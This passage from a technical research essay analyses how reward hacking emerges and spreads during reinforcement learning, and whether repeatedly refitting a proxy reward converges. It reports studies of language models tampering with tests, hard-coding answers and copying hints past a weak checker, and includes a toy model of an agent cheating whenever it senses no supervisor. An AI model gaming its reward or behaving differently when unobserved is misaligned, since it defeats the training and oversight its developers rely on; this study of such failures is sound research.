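| 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 220 |
| 0.16% | More than 100 | 29 | 421 |

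The simple growth equation works well for the two most common words but underestimates the delay for the rest. The ordinary gradient overestimates the delay wherever the comparison is possible. Five words are too few to choose an equation, especially since some words may be easier than others to fit into a story.

### Where training departs from the growth equation

The equation wrongly lets an exploit grow from the first step, even if no rollout contains it. If each attempt has a 0.001 chance of using the exploit, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a problem uses it is $1 - 0.999^{16}$, or about 1.6%. With 64 attempts it is about 6.2%, which helps explain why more rollouts can make the onset earlier.

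For very rare exploits, discovery can take far longer than growth. If an exploit appears in one rollout in a million, a standard step of 256 rollouts has a 0.026% chance of containing it. The average wait would be about 3,900 steps, while the growth equation gives only 138 steps for the exploit's rate to rise from one in a million to one half. One run in ten would find the exploit by about step 410, and one in ten would still not have found it by step 9,000. These differences in discovery time, along with the randomness of later rollouts, may explain some of the variation that Deng and colleagues found between repeated runs.

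The speed $k$ also changes during training. GRPO, the method used in the LeetCode experiments, takes the difference between each attempt's reward and the average for that problem, then divides it by the spread of those rewards. A single success among 16 attempts therefore receives almost four times the weight of a success when half of them succeed. If all 16 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem. A hack therefore gains most when honest attempts at the same problem fail, and its advantage shrinks as the model's honest work improves. A constant positive $k$ cannot produce the rebound that Wu and Tang observed, in which tampering fell before it took over. Deng and colleagues also lowered the learning rate over most of each run, so an exploit found late would spread more slowly.

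A single share $x$ also doesn't capture how hacks spread from problem to problem. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to rank training problems by how strongly a hack on one would encourage hacks on the others. The top-ranked problem was about coloring a grid, and the model's code for it returned memorized answers for three grid sizes and 0 for every other size. This kind of memorization was rare early on, so a developer who only counts how often each kind of failure occurs could overlook the one that will spread.

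*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) replaces the constant $k$ with a rate that depends on the current policy. It studies an automatic checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and tracks the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Two effects determine whether this share grows. The first either favors hacks or is zero, and it strengthens as hacks become more common. The second can favor or disfavor hacks, depending on whether the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also help hacks.

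When the two effects oppose each other, there can be a tipping point. Suppose the effect that favors hacks equals the hacked share and the opposing effect is fixed at 0.2. A run that starts with a hacked share of 19% would drift toward honest answers, and one that starts at 21% would drift toward hacks. Each run changes continuously, but the final behavior jumps as the starting share crosses 20%. In real training both effects change as the model learns, so the tipping point could move or disappear. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, the rate of correct answers rose when the hacked share started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell throughout when it started at 50%. The starting share therefore matters, but three values are too few to show an abrupt boundary.

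Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a mostly wrong hint that ended in the correct pair. The model first learned to imitate examples that contained equal numbers of hacks and correct answers. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of its answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Hacks probably took over because copying a hint is easier than replacing every digit correctly, so attempts to copy would fail less often and earn more on average. The growth equation predicts no takeover if one compares only accepted answers, because an accepted hack and a correct answer earn the same reward.

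### Exploits that need a minimum of ability

Some exploits are impossible until the agent has enough precision. Suppose an exploit in a driving task requires an acceleration between 0.22 and 0.28 meters per second squared, and the simulator rounds every action to a multiple of some step. The agent cannot use the exploit with a step of 0.5, but it can with a step of 0.25. A step of 0.1 rules it out again, because the nearest options are 0.2 and 0.3. Once the step is smaller than 0.06, some option always falls inside the range. The change is a true jump because the exploit becomes possible all at once. Skalse and colleagues found that hackability depends on the set of available policies, so the same pair of rewards can be safe with coarse actions and hackable with finer ones. The traffic experiment with finer actions did not identify a threshold of this kind.

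Better perception can instead change which action earns the most proxy reward. Imagine an agent that is supervised half the time. Honest work earns a proxy reward of 1, while cheating earns 2 if nobody is watching and −2 if somebody is. The agent has a signal that correctly indicates whether a supervisor is present with probability $a$. When the signal indicates that nobody is there, cheating earns $4a - 2$ on average, which exceeds 1 once $a$ passes 0.75. Even if $a$ increases smoothly, the agent suddenly starts cheating at that point whenever the signal indicates that it is alone.

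Planning has a similar effect when an exploit's reward is delayed. Suppose the exploit gives a reward of 3 after four steps, while honest work gives 1 immediately. If the agent discounts each step of delay by a factor $\gamma$, the exploit is better once $3\gamma^4 > 1$, or $\gamma > 0.76$. Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward fell less severely in short-sighted agents, which fits this account but does not show a threshold.

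Beigi and colleagues provide the closest evidence from language models. In their coding environment, hacking became visible only in models large enough to show a measurable ability to predict what the evaluator would accept. They describe this pattern as "threshold-like" and found it in more than one model family. They also found that safety behavior can partly suppress hacking in a model that has the ability, so in that environment the ability seems necessary for visible hacking but not sufficient. The apparent threshold could still depend on how sensitive the test for the ability is, since a model may have a weak ability before the test detects it.

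Showing a model examples of an exploit can help to distinguish a lack of skill from a failure to find the exploit. In the arithmetic puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues, two models did not learn to hack through reinforcement learning alone, but did after imitating a data set with a few cheating solutions. They probably had the skill already but had not found the exploit. The early failures that Wu and Tang observed suggest a lack of skill, because those models were already attempting the exploit.

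### How longer training can sharpen the switch

These mechanisms can operate together, and a true jump in the best policy may then appear in an experiment as a steep curve. Return to the agent that chooses between honest work and an exploit, and suppose that larger networks make the exploit more reliable. Let the exploit start in 0.1% of rollouts and spread according to the growth equation, with $k$ equal to its advantage, $2q - 1$. The share of rollouts that exploit at the end is then:

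| Chance that the exploit succeeds | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.01% | About 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.51 | 0.7% | About 100% |
| 0.53 | 29% | About 100% |
| 0.55 | 96% | About 100% |

The best policy switches at a success rate of 0.50 in both columns. After 100 steps, however, the agent at 0.51 still looks honest because its exploit has only a slight advantage and spreads slowly. The exploit's share reaches half only at a success rate of about 0.535. After 1,000 steps, the curve is ten times as steep, and the share reaches half just above 0.503.

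A researcher could test what causes a sudden drop between network sizes by training the same networks for different lengths of time. If the drop occurs because two behaviors have changed rank, longer training should make it sharper and move it toward smaller networks. If the best policy changes gradually, as it might with insulin doses, the decline should stay gradual however long the networks train.

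## What do convergence proofs for refitting assume about each step?

The best-known proof that repeatedly refitting a proxy converges is in *Performative Prediction*. The proof assumes a limit on how far the data can shift with each change in the model.

### The distribution map

Write $\theta$ for the parameters of the deployed model. The *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}$ gives, for every possible model, the distribution of the data that deploying it brings about. In the bank's case, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ describes the applicants and their repayments under the interest rates that follow from the bank's predictions. Let $L(\varphi, \theta)$ be the average loss, or error, of a model $\varphi$ on the data that deploying $\theta$ brings about. One round of refitting replaces $\theta$ with

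$$G(\theta) = \arg\min_{\varphi} L(\varphi, \theta).$$

At each step, the designer collects data under the current model and then picks the model with the smallest average loss on those data. The map from the deployed model to the data distribution must stay the same from round to round. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe this as a lack of memory, meaning the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed.

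The proof measures the shift in the data with the *Wasserstein-1* distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If two distributions are pictured as heaps of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it moves. For example, if a new proxy makes half of an agent's answers ten words longer and leaves the rest unchanged, the distribution of answer lengths moves by five words.

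The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ is a limit on this distance relative to the change in the model. For every pair of models $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

$$W_1(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')) \leq \varepsilon\,\|\theta - \theta'\|.$$

The proof also assumes that the loss is smooth and strongly convex. The *smoothness* constant $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the data. (The published definition also applies this limit to changes in the model, but the argument below doesn't need that.) *Strong convexity* $\gamma$ means that the loss curves upward like a bowl, with a slope that rises by at least $\gamma$ per unit of movement in the model. A shift in the data tilts the bowl, but if the bowl is strongly curved, its lowest point moves little.

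### Why refitting settles

Perdomo and colleagues combine these into the contraction factor

$$\rho = \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}$$

and prove that refitting converges to a single stable point whenever $\rho < 1$.

If two models a distance $d$ apart are each deployed and then refitted on the data that results, sensitivity implies that the two sets of data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$. The second refitted model minimizes the loss on the data it was fitted to, so the slope of that loss is zero there. At the same point, the slope of the loss on the first model's data is at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Since the slope changes by at least $\gamma$ per unit of distance, the first refitted model, which minimizes this loss, is at most $\varepsilon\beta d/\gamma = \rho d$ from the second.

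If $\rho$ is below 1, each round brings any two models closer together, so successive corrections shrink and the loop settles. One of the two models can be the stable point itself, which refitting leaves where it is. The distance to it after $t$ rounds is then at most $\rho^t$ times the initial distance:

| $\rho$ | Largest share of the distance left after 10 rounds | Rounds that guarantee 1% or less |
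|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 459 |

A guarantee of convergence can therefore be of little practical use. After four rounds of retraining at $\rho = 0.9$, the proxy could still be 66% of its original distance from the stable point.

These are worst-case guarantees, and real loops can do better. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who adjust their finances in response to a bank's model. They also tested a version of refitting that takes only one small step toward the best fit in each round, which is proven to converge only at even lower sensitivity. None of their simulations met that requirement, yet this version still converged when the sensitivity was small. When $\rho$ is above 1, convergence is no longer guaranteed, but it may still happen.

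Refitting can still fail to converge, even in very simple problems. Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, the outcome it brings about is $1 + \varepsilon\theta$, and the loss is the squared error, so $\beta = \gamma$ and $\rho = \varepsilon$. Refitting sets the new model equal to the last outcome. Starting from 0 with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the refitted models are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. With $\varepsilon = 2$, they are 1, 3, 7 and so on, growing without bound and moving away from the stable point at −1.

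The proofs assume that the loss curves enough and that the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is a straight line and the model is a single number between −1 and 1. The best fit is always at one end of that range, and refitting flips between the two ends forever, however weakly the data respond.

A designer can add curvature by penalizing large parameters, but Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that this may remove the meaningful stable points. In the runaway example, adding a penalty of $3\theta^2$ to the squared error makes each refit a quarter of the last outcome, and the loop now converges to 0.5. But a model of 0.5 brings about an outcome of 2, so the stable prediction is wrong by 1.5.

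### From predictions to rewards

Wolf and colleagues apply this framework to repeated training of language models. The deployed model is the reward model, and the data are answers from an agent trained on it. The loss is the reward model's error in predicting which answers people prefer. The distribution map then covers an entire training run, from the reward model the agent trains on to the answers the trained agent gives.

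A reward model can be stable without producing good behavior. It may score excellent answers too low, and if its agent never gives those answers, the new data won't reveal the mistake.

The translation is inexact in several ways. The map has to give the same data whenever the designer deploys the same reward model. It doesn't if each round continues training the agent from the previous round, because the agent's answers then depend on earlier reward models too. Starting every round from the same base agent avoids this, but results still vary between random seeds. The map can include that variation, though a developer who trains one agent per round sees the result of only one seed. Judges who become stricter after noticing a hack would also change the map.

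The basic theorem assumes unlimited data from the latest model alone, whereas developers have limited samples and may pool comparisons from every round. Perdomo and colleagues also prove a version for limited samples, but it requires $\rho$ below ½, and the number of samples in their guarantee grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data. With ten dimensions, halving the target error multiplies that number by about a thousand, and text has far more than ten dimensions.

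The loss fits these assumptions worst. Reward models usually estimate the chance that people prefer one answer to another from the difference between the two rewards. Adding a constant to every reward changes none of these differences, so the loss is flat in that direction and $\gamma$ is zero. Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that this kind of loss isn't strongly convex unless the designer adds a penalty. Even with respect to the differences, the curvature falls from 0.25 when two answers have equal rewards to 0.0066 when their rewards are 5 apart. A confident reward model can therefore have a much higher $\rho$ than an uncertain one, even if the agent responds to both in the same way.

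Neural networks add another difficulty because their loss is generally not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this by measuring changes in the model's predictions instead of its parameters. The proof needs a stricter measure of how far the data shift, the $\chi^2$ divergence, which is infinite if one model brings about data that another never does. This condition is hard to meet when an agent might discover an exploit. If an exploit goes from 10% of answers to 50%, the divergence is about 1.8. If it goes from 0.1% to 50%, the divergence is about 249, although the earth mover's distance is only a quarter larger than in the first case.

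Wolf and colleagues doubt that the sensitivity condition generally holds in this setting, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy. They give this as a reason not to expect guaranteed convergence, but they do not measure $\varepsilon$.

### Change per unit of proxy

Measuring $\varepsilon$ requires comparing the end results of training on different proxies, which is easy to confuse with measuring how fast a model changes during training. In the experiment that rewarded the word "absolutely", the model that answers directly went from using the word in 19% of responses to 95% within 30 steps. The bonus stayed the same throughout, so that rise gives no estimate of $\varepsilon$. A researcher could estimate it by training one model with a bonus of 0.50 standard deviations and another with 0.49, then comparing their behavior after training. The two might end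 up almost identical even if both changed suddenly during training, while two models that changed slowly could still finish far apart.

The theorem covers one distribution map at a time, and a larger network has its own map and its own $\varepsilon$. So $\varepsilon$ does not measure change per unit of capability either.

The proxy's units also need care. Wolf and colleagues point out that multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves its ranking of policies unchanged, so reward models with very different parameters can favor the same behavior. Models with nearly equal parameters can also favor opposite behaviors, and these are the pairs that matter, because the limit has to hold for every pair.

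In the ramp example, the agent switches from blocking to merging when the penalty for a stopped car passes about 0.5714. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.2 has no effect on its behavior, but raising it from 0.571 to 0.572 changes the share of rollouts with a blocked ramp from 1 to 0, a shift of 1,000 per unit of penalty. Closer penalties on either side of the switching point give larger ratios, so no finite $\varepsilon$ bounds them all. The average ratio over many pairs of penalties could still be small.

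### When the response jumps

With a jump like this, there may be no model that refitting leaves unchanged. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the model is a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is again the squared error. The outcome is 0 if the model is ½ or more, and 1 otherwise. A designer who deploys 0 sees an outcome of 1 and refits to 1, then sees an outcome of 0 and refits to 0, so the models alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

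No stable point exists, because every model produces the outcome on the other side of the cut-off. The loss has all the smoothness and curvature that the theorem requires, so the failure comes only from the map. Refitting also has the largest possible squared error, 1, in every round, while a designer who kept the model at ½ would have an error of ¼.

A continuous response can cause the same trouble if it is steep enough. Replace the cut-off with a smooth curve, so that the outcome is

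$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{k(\theta - 1/2)}}.$$

A larger $k$ makes the drop around ½ steeper. The sensitivity is the curve's steepest slope, $k/4$. There is now a stable point at ½ for every $k$. Starting from 0.4 with $k = 2$, the successive models are 0.55, 0.48 and 0.51, and they settle at ½. With $k = 8$, the sensitivity is 2, and the models are 0.69, 0.18, 0.93 and 0.03, eventually alternating between about 0.02 and 0.98. Making the response continuous restores a stable point, but refitting reaches it only if the response is also not too steep, so the steepness of a change in behavior matters more for convergence than whether the change is a true jump.

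Jumps of this kind also arise outside toy problems. Farina and Perdomo describe schools that offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. A student's actual chance of graduating then jumps at the cut-off, and a small change in the model moves some students across it. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) proves that people's combined response to a model also necessarily has discontinuities if everyone responds in the way that serves them best, as the standard model assumes. An agent that always finds the policy with the highest proxy reward closely resembles these people.

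### Just above the limit

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding an approximately stable point is *PPAD-complete* when $\rho$ is just above 1, so no alternative to refitting is likely to find one quickly in every case. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known fast general method. Its complete problems are the hardest in the class and include finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

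Hard problems appear at values of $\rho$ closer to 1 as the designer demands more accuracy. At a tolerance of 0.001, some problems with $\rho$ around 1.07 are hard, and at 0.0001, some with $\rho$ around 1.007 are. Fast methods exist when $\rho$ exceeds 1 by a much smaller amount, on the order of the fourth power of the tolerance. Some hard problems have a quadratic loss and data that respond linearly to the model, so the difficulty doesn't require an unusual loss or a jump in how the data respond.

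A second result is that if a method can learn about the problem only by deploying models and refitting, then in the worst case the number of refits it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This result does not depend on any conjecture about which problems are hard. Its setting is closer to the designer's position, since she usually learns how an agent responds to a proxy by training an agent on that proxy.

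Both results concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast on every problem (the first only if PPAD problems are hard), but an ordinary problem may still be easy. For example, the runaway example has $\rho = 2$, but you can find its stable point with a line of algebra. A designer who adjusts one penalty can try a range of values, however sensitive the agent is. Problems with many parameters may also have helpful structure. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a stable point in the standard version of strategic classification, where people alter their data to get a better decision. They suspect that it may be easier.

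The hardness result is about finding a single stable model. But Farina and Perdomo prove that a designer who instead picks at random from a suitable sequence of models can achieve a form of stability, however high the sensitivity.

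## Does a sudden onset of reward hacking break that assumption?

A sudden onset of reward hacking does not by itself break the sensitivity condition. That condition limits how much behavior shifts when the proxy changes, not when the agent changes. An agent that suddenly starts hacking as it becomes more capable may still respond smoothly to changes in the proxy before and after the onset.

Suppose a language model can fill a share $x$ of its answers with flattery. Flattery adds $0.8x - x^2$ to the proxy reward, because judges like flattery only in small amounts. If the designer subtracts a penalty of $\theta x$, the share that maximizes the reward is $(0.8 - \theta)/2$. A small model that has never learned to flatter uses none, whatever the penalty. A larger model that has learned to flatter fills 40% of its answers with it when there is no penalty, so flattery jumps from 0 to 40% as the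 model grows. But raising the penalty by 0.1 lowers the larger model's share by only five percentage points, so the sensitivity of the share to the penalty is 0.5 for the larger model and 0 for the small one.

If the designer refits by setting the penalty to the share of flattery she last observed, the contraction factor for the large model is also 0.5. Her penalties run 0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.25 and settle near 0.27. The jump in ability changed the penalty she settles on but did not stop refitting from converging.

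A sudden onset of reward hacking breaks the assumption in *Performative Prediction* that the distribution map stays the same from round to round. A designer who deploys the same proxy before and after the agent learns to flatter will see different data, so she needs a theorem that allows the map to change.

Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, provide one. Write $\mathcal{D}_t$ for the map in round $t$. Their condition is

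$$W_1(\mathcal{D}_i(\theta), \mathcal{D}_t(\theta')) \leq s\,|i - t| + \varepsilon\,\|\theta - \theta'\|.$$

The data can shift by at most $s$ per round while the proxy stays the same, and $\varepsilon$ is the usual sensitivity. Growth in the agent's abilities enters through $s$ and changes in the proxy through $\varepsilon$, but only $\varepsilon$ affects the contraction factor.

### When the agent improves between refits

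Let $\bar\theta_t$ be the stable point for the agent as it is in round $t$, and let $e_t$ be the distance from the deployed proxy to that point. Refitting brings the proxy to within $\rho e_t$ of $\bar\theta_t$. If the agent then improves, the stable point moves to $\bar\theta_{t+1}$, and the new distance is at most the old one plus the length of that move:

$$e_{t+1} \leq \rho\,e_t + \|\bar\theta_{t+1} - \bar\theta_t\|.$$

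If the proxy has settled and a new ability then moves the stable point once, the proxy's distance from the new stable point shrinks to 1% of that move within 7 rounds at $\rho = 0.5$, or 44 at $\rho = 0.9$. This is the same as from any other starting point, so a sudden onset takes no more rounds to correct than an equally bad initial proxy.

Repeated jumps are harder to follow. If the stable point moves by 1 every ten rounds and $\rho$ is 0.9, the worst-case distance is about 1.54 after each jump and 0.54 just before the next one. At $\rho = 0.5$, the worst-case distance just before the next jump is only about 0.001. If the stable point moves by up to $m$ in every round, the distance eventually stays within about $m/(1-\rho)$, which is $2m$ at $\rho = 0.5$ and $10m$ at $\rho = 0.9$.

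The contraction factor also affects how far the stable point can move. The bounds of Cutler and colleagues imply that if the data shift by at most $s$ between two rounds under any fixed proxy, the stable point moves by at most

$$\frac{\beta s}{\gamma - \varepsilon\beta} = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{s}{1-\rho}.$$

In the flattery example, $s$ is 0.4 and the bound is 0.8, but the stable point moves by only 0.27. With a higher contraction factor, the stable point may move further and the designer takes longer to reach it. If $\beta = \gamma$ and there is a shift of $s$ in every round, these two effects together allow a lasting error of up to $4s$ at $\rho = 0.5$ and $100s$ at $\rho = 0.9$.

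Published results of this kind mostly cover designers who take one small step toward the best fit in each round. Wood, Bianchin and Dall'Anese (2021), in *Online Projected Gradient Descent for Stochastic Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, prove the same inequality for that method, with $\rho$ replaced by

$$\lambda = \max\{|1 - \eta\gamma|,\ |1 - \eta\beta|\} + \eta\beta\varepsilon,$$

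where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\beta = \gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a step of 0.5 gives $\lambda = 0.75$ and a long-run error of up to $4m$, compared with $2m$ for complete refits. A step of 0.1 gives $\lambda = 0.95$ and up to $20m$. Small steps leave the designer further behind a changing agent.

Large steps have their own cost when she sees only a sample of the agent's behavior. For a designer who updates the model after each sample, Cutler and colleagues split the expected squared error into what remains of the starting error, the error from sampling noise, and the error from the movement of the stable point. Suppose that $\gamma - \varepsilon\beta = 1$, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the stable point moves by 0.01 at each step. Up to a constant factor, the lasting errors are:

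| Step size | Error from noise | Error from movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.030 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0006 |

The middle row is close to the best possible choice. But choosing it requires knowing how fast the stable point moves, and a designer facing a sudden onset would not know that in advance.

They limit the average squared movement, which allows rare jumps. A 1% chance of moving by 1 at each step counts the same as moving by 0.1 at every step. However, the bound describes the average over many possible runs, and the designer has only one. Cutler and colleagues also prove bounds that hold with high probability in a single run, but these assume that very large movements are extremely unlikely.

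All of this depends on $\rho$ staying below 1 after the agent improves, which Wood and colleagues require in every round. The loop can still recover from a short exception if a stable point exists. Three rounds at $\rho = 1.5$ could multiply the distance to that point by about 3.4, and two rounds at 0.5 would undo that. But Cutler and colleagues show that even when $\rho$ is exactly 1, there may be no stable point. If the outcome is always the deployed number plus 1, every refit adds 1 and the loop never settles.

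### When a new ability makes the response jump

Greater ability can also make an agent's response to the proxy discontinuous. The earlier agent can get a reward of 1 from honest work or try an exploit that gives 2 with probability $q$. If the designer subtracts a penalty $\theta$ for each attempt, the exploit gives $2q - \theta$ on average, and the agent uses it whenever $\theta$ is below $2q - 1$.

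| Chance that the exploit succeeds | Smallest penalty that stops the agent |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | None needed |
| 0.55 | 0.1 |
| 0.80 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 |

At $q = 0.4$ the agent works honestly at every penalty, including zero, so its sensitivity is 0. At $q = 0.8$ its behavior flips at a penalty of 0.6, so no finite $\varepsilon$ applies, as with the ramp penalty. As $q$ grows from 0.4 to 0.8, the agent goes through a phase transition and stops meeting the sensitivity condition. Both happen because the agent picks whichever of two behaviors yields more reward, and has no intermediate option.

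Pan and colleagues' traffic agents may be like this, and their COVID agents may be more like the model that flatters. To confirm either guess, someone would have to train agents from both sides of each transition on a range of slightly different proxies.

Now suppose the designer refits by setting the penalty to the share of rollouts that exploited in the last round. This penalty minimizes squared error if she scores each exploit as 1 and each honest rollout as 0. At $q = 0.8$ the penalties alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, and the agent exploits in half of all rounds. The same alternation occurred in the earlier example with a cut-off at ½.

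Moving more cautiously does not solve this. If she moves the penalty only a tenth of the way toward the latest exploit rate, it ends up wandering between about 0.54 and 0.64. The agent then exploits in about 59% of rounds, which is slightly worse than before. (When the penalty stays within a fixed range and always moves by the same fraction, its long-run average has to equal the average exploit rate. A penalty that hovers near 0.6 therefore goes with exploitation in about 60% of rounds.)

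She could also add $\theta^2$ to the loss to discourage large penalties, which makes each refit give half the penalty it otherwise would. If the penalty starts at 0, she sees exploits in every rollout and sets it to 0.5. That is below 0.6, so the agent keeps exploiting, and the next refit gives 0.5 again. The loop is stable after one refit, but the agent hacks in every rollout from then on.

### When the response is steep but continuous

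The bonus for varied behavior described earlier turns the jump into a slope. If the bonus has weight $c$, the exploit rate of the agent at $q = 0.8$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.6 - \theta)/c}}.$$

The steepest slope of this curve is $1/(4c)$, so at $c = 0.1$ both the sensitivity and $\rho$ are 2.5. Like the steep curve in the previous section, this one has a stable point (at a penalty of about 0.57), but refitting from 0 ends up alternating between about 0.02 and 0.997.

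More randomness would satisfy the condition, since any $c$ above 0.25 brings the sensitivity below 1. At $c = 0.3$, refitting converges to a penalty of about 0.55. The penalty equals the exploit rate at a stable point, so the agent still exploits in about 55% of rollouts. With that much randomness and no penalty, a weaker agent with $q = 0.4$ would also exploit about a third of the time, even though it has nothing to gain.

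Small steps do help when the agent's response is continuous. With $c = 0.1$, a designer who moves the penalty $\theta$ three-tenths of the way toward the latest exploit rate gets 0, 0.30, 0.50, 0.57, which is already close to the stable value. This works because a higher penalty reduces exploitation, which lowers the target for the next penalty. If raising $\theta$ instead raised the target by even more, as in the runaway loop where the outcome was $1 + 2\theta$, small steps would only slow the runaway.

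A designer with one penalty can usually find a step size that works. With many parameters, some corrections may amplify each other while others cancel out. The hardness results of Anagnostides and colleagues also apply to continuous responses.

Longer training, which can sharpen a switch as the agent's abilities grow, can also make its response to the proxy steeper. Suppose each round trains a fresh agent for $T$ steps and that the exploit spreads according to the growth equation described earlier, at a speed equal to its advantage, $0.6 - \theta$. If the exploit starts in a share $x_0$ of rollouts, its final share is

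$$x_T = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-x_0}{x_0}\,e^{-(0.6-\theta)T}}.$$

The steepest slope of this curve with respect to the penalty is $T/4$, so the sensitivity is 25 after 100 steps and 250 after 1,000. Training for fewer than four steps would satisfy the condition, but the agent would learn almost nothing.

### Choosing among proxies at random

Even when no single proxy is stable, a random mixture of several can be. The proof by Farina and Perdomo uses *regret*, which compares the losses of the deployed models with those of the best fixed model in hindsight. After $T$ rounds, with model $\theta_t$ and data $z_t$ in round $t$, the average regret is

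$$\frac{1}{T}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(z_t;\theta_t) - \min_{\theta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t;\theta)\right].$$

A *no-regret* procedure chooses each model so that this quantity shrinks toward zero or falls below it, whatever data arrive. Many standard methods, including gradient descent with suitable step sizes, do this when the loss is convex.

Suppose the designer deploys one of the $T$ models, chosen uniformly at random. On average, the data it brings about match the data she has already seen, apart from sampling noise. Low regret means that no single model would have done much better on those data, so she has little reason to replace the mixture, which is how Farina and Perdomo define its stability. This holds however far the data shift between one model and the next, because no-regret methods are designed to handle data that an opponent chooses after seeing the model, and an agent that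 reacts abruptly is no worse than such an opponent.

Refitting becomes a no-regret procedure for a strongly convex loss if the designer fits each new model to the data from all past rounds. In the penalty example, she then sets $\theta$ to the average exploit rate so far. For the agent at $q = 0.8$ that always takes the better-paid option, and works honestly if the two are tied, this gives:

| Round | Penalty | Does the agent exploit? |
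|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.67 | No |
| 5 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.60 | No |
| 7 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.57 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.63 | No |
| 10 | 0.56 | Yes |

The swings shrink and the penalty settles near 0.6. For this loss, Farina and Perdomo's bound on the average regret is $(1 + \log T)/T$, or about 0.06 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000.

But the agent doesn't settle, and it exploits in three of every five rounds. The mixture is stable because a penalty of 0.6 is the best single prediction for an agent that exploits that often. The mixture's long-run average squared error is 0.24, and no fixed penalty has a lower error on the same data.

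A more capable agent does more harm under the same guarantee. At $q = 0.95$, the penalty settles near 0.9 and the agent exploits in about 90% of rounds.

Deploying the average penalty doesn't have the same effect as choosing among the penalties at random, because the agent responds to the penalty it faces. The average over many rounds is slightly below 0.6, and the agent would exploit every time if the designer deployed that average permanently.

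In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) define a slightly stricter form of stability for mixtures. They prove that if $\rho$ is at most 1 and the loss meets the usual conditions, averaging a mixture that is stable in this sense gives a stable model. This includes $\rho = 1$, where ordinary refitting has no guarantee. Their method could also help when $\rho$ is just below 1, because the number of deployments it needs doesn't grow as $\rho$ approaches 1.

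Their method finds a stable mixture with far fewer deployments when the designer wants high accuracy and the model has few parameters. With one penalty, it works much like binary search. The designer tries 0.5 and sees exploitation, so she looks higher. She tries 0.75 and sees none, so she looks lower. After ten trials, the remaining range is about 0.001 wide. The method then mixes penalties on either side of 0.6, with 60% of the weight on those just below it. The agent still exploits about as often as before.

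For a model with $d$ parameters, the number of deployments the newer method needs grows roughly as $d\log(1/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the allowed error. In the earlier results, the number grows as a power of $1/\tau$, though for gradient descent it doesn't depend directly on $d$. The newer method therefore suits a reward with a few adjustable weights better than a neural reward model with billions of parameters, where even one deployment per parameter would be infeasible.

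Both guarantees still need a convex loss, which rules out most neural networks. The follow-up paper gives a non-convex loss, with a single parameter between 0 and 1, for which every mixture misses stability by at least ¼.

### What a stable loop still allows

Farina and Perdomo point out that a stable model can have the largest loss of any model when each is scored on the data that results from deploying it.

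In the penalty example, even minimizing the loss would not stop the exploit. A fixed penalty just below 0.6 has a squared error of about 0.16, the lowest any penalty can approach, yet the agent exploits in every rollout. A penalty of 0.7 ends the exploit, but its squared error is 0.49 because it predicts a 70% exploit rate and the designer sees none. The loss measures how accurately the penalty predicts hacking, so minimizing it favors a penalty that allows some hacking.

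Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that can depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. The same argument covers an agent that gains abilities between refits, so a sudden onset doesn't invalidate this guarantee. But the guarantee compares the designer's choices only with keeping a single model throughout, so it can hold even if the designer responds very slowly.

Suppose the agent has $q = 0.4$ for 50 rounds and works honestly, so the average exploit rate and the penalty are both zero. It then improves to $q = 0.8$ and starts exploiting. Because the penalty depends on the average over all past rounds, it rises slowly. After $n$ rounds of exploiting it is $n/(50 + n)$, which reaches 0.6 only when $n = 75$. The agent therefore hacks for 75 consecutive rounds before the penalty first stops it. In general, the delay is one and a half times as long as the quiet period.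 A designer who looked only at the latest round would respond after one round, but the penalty would go back to alternating between 0 and 1.

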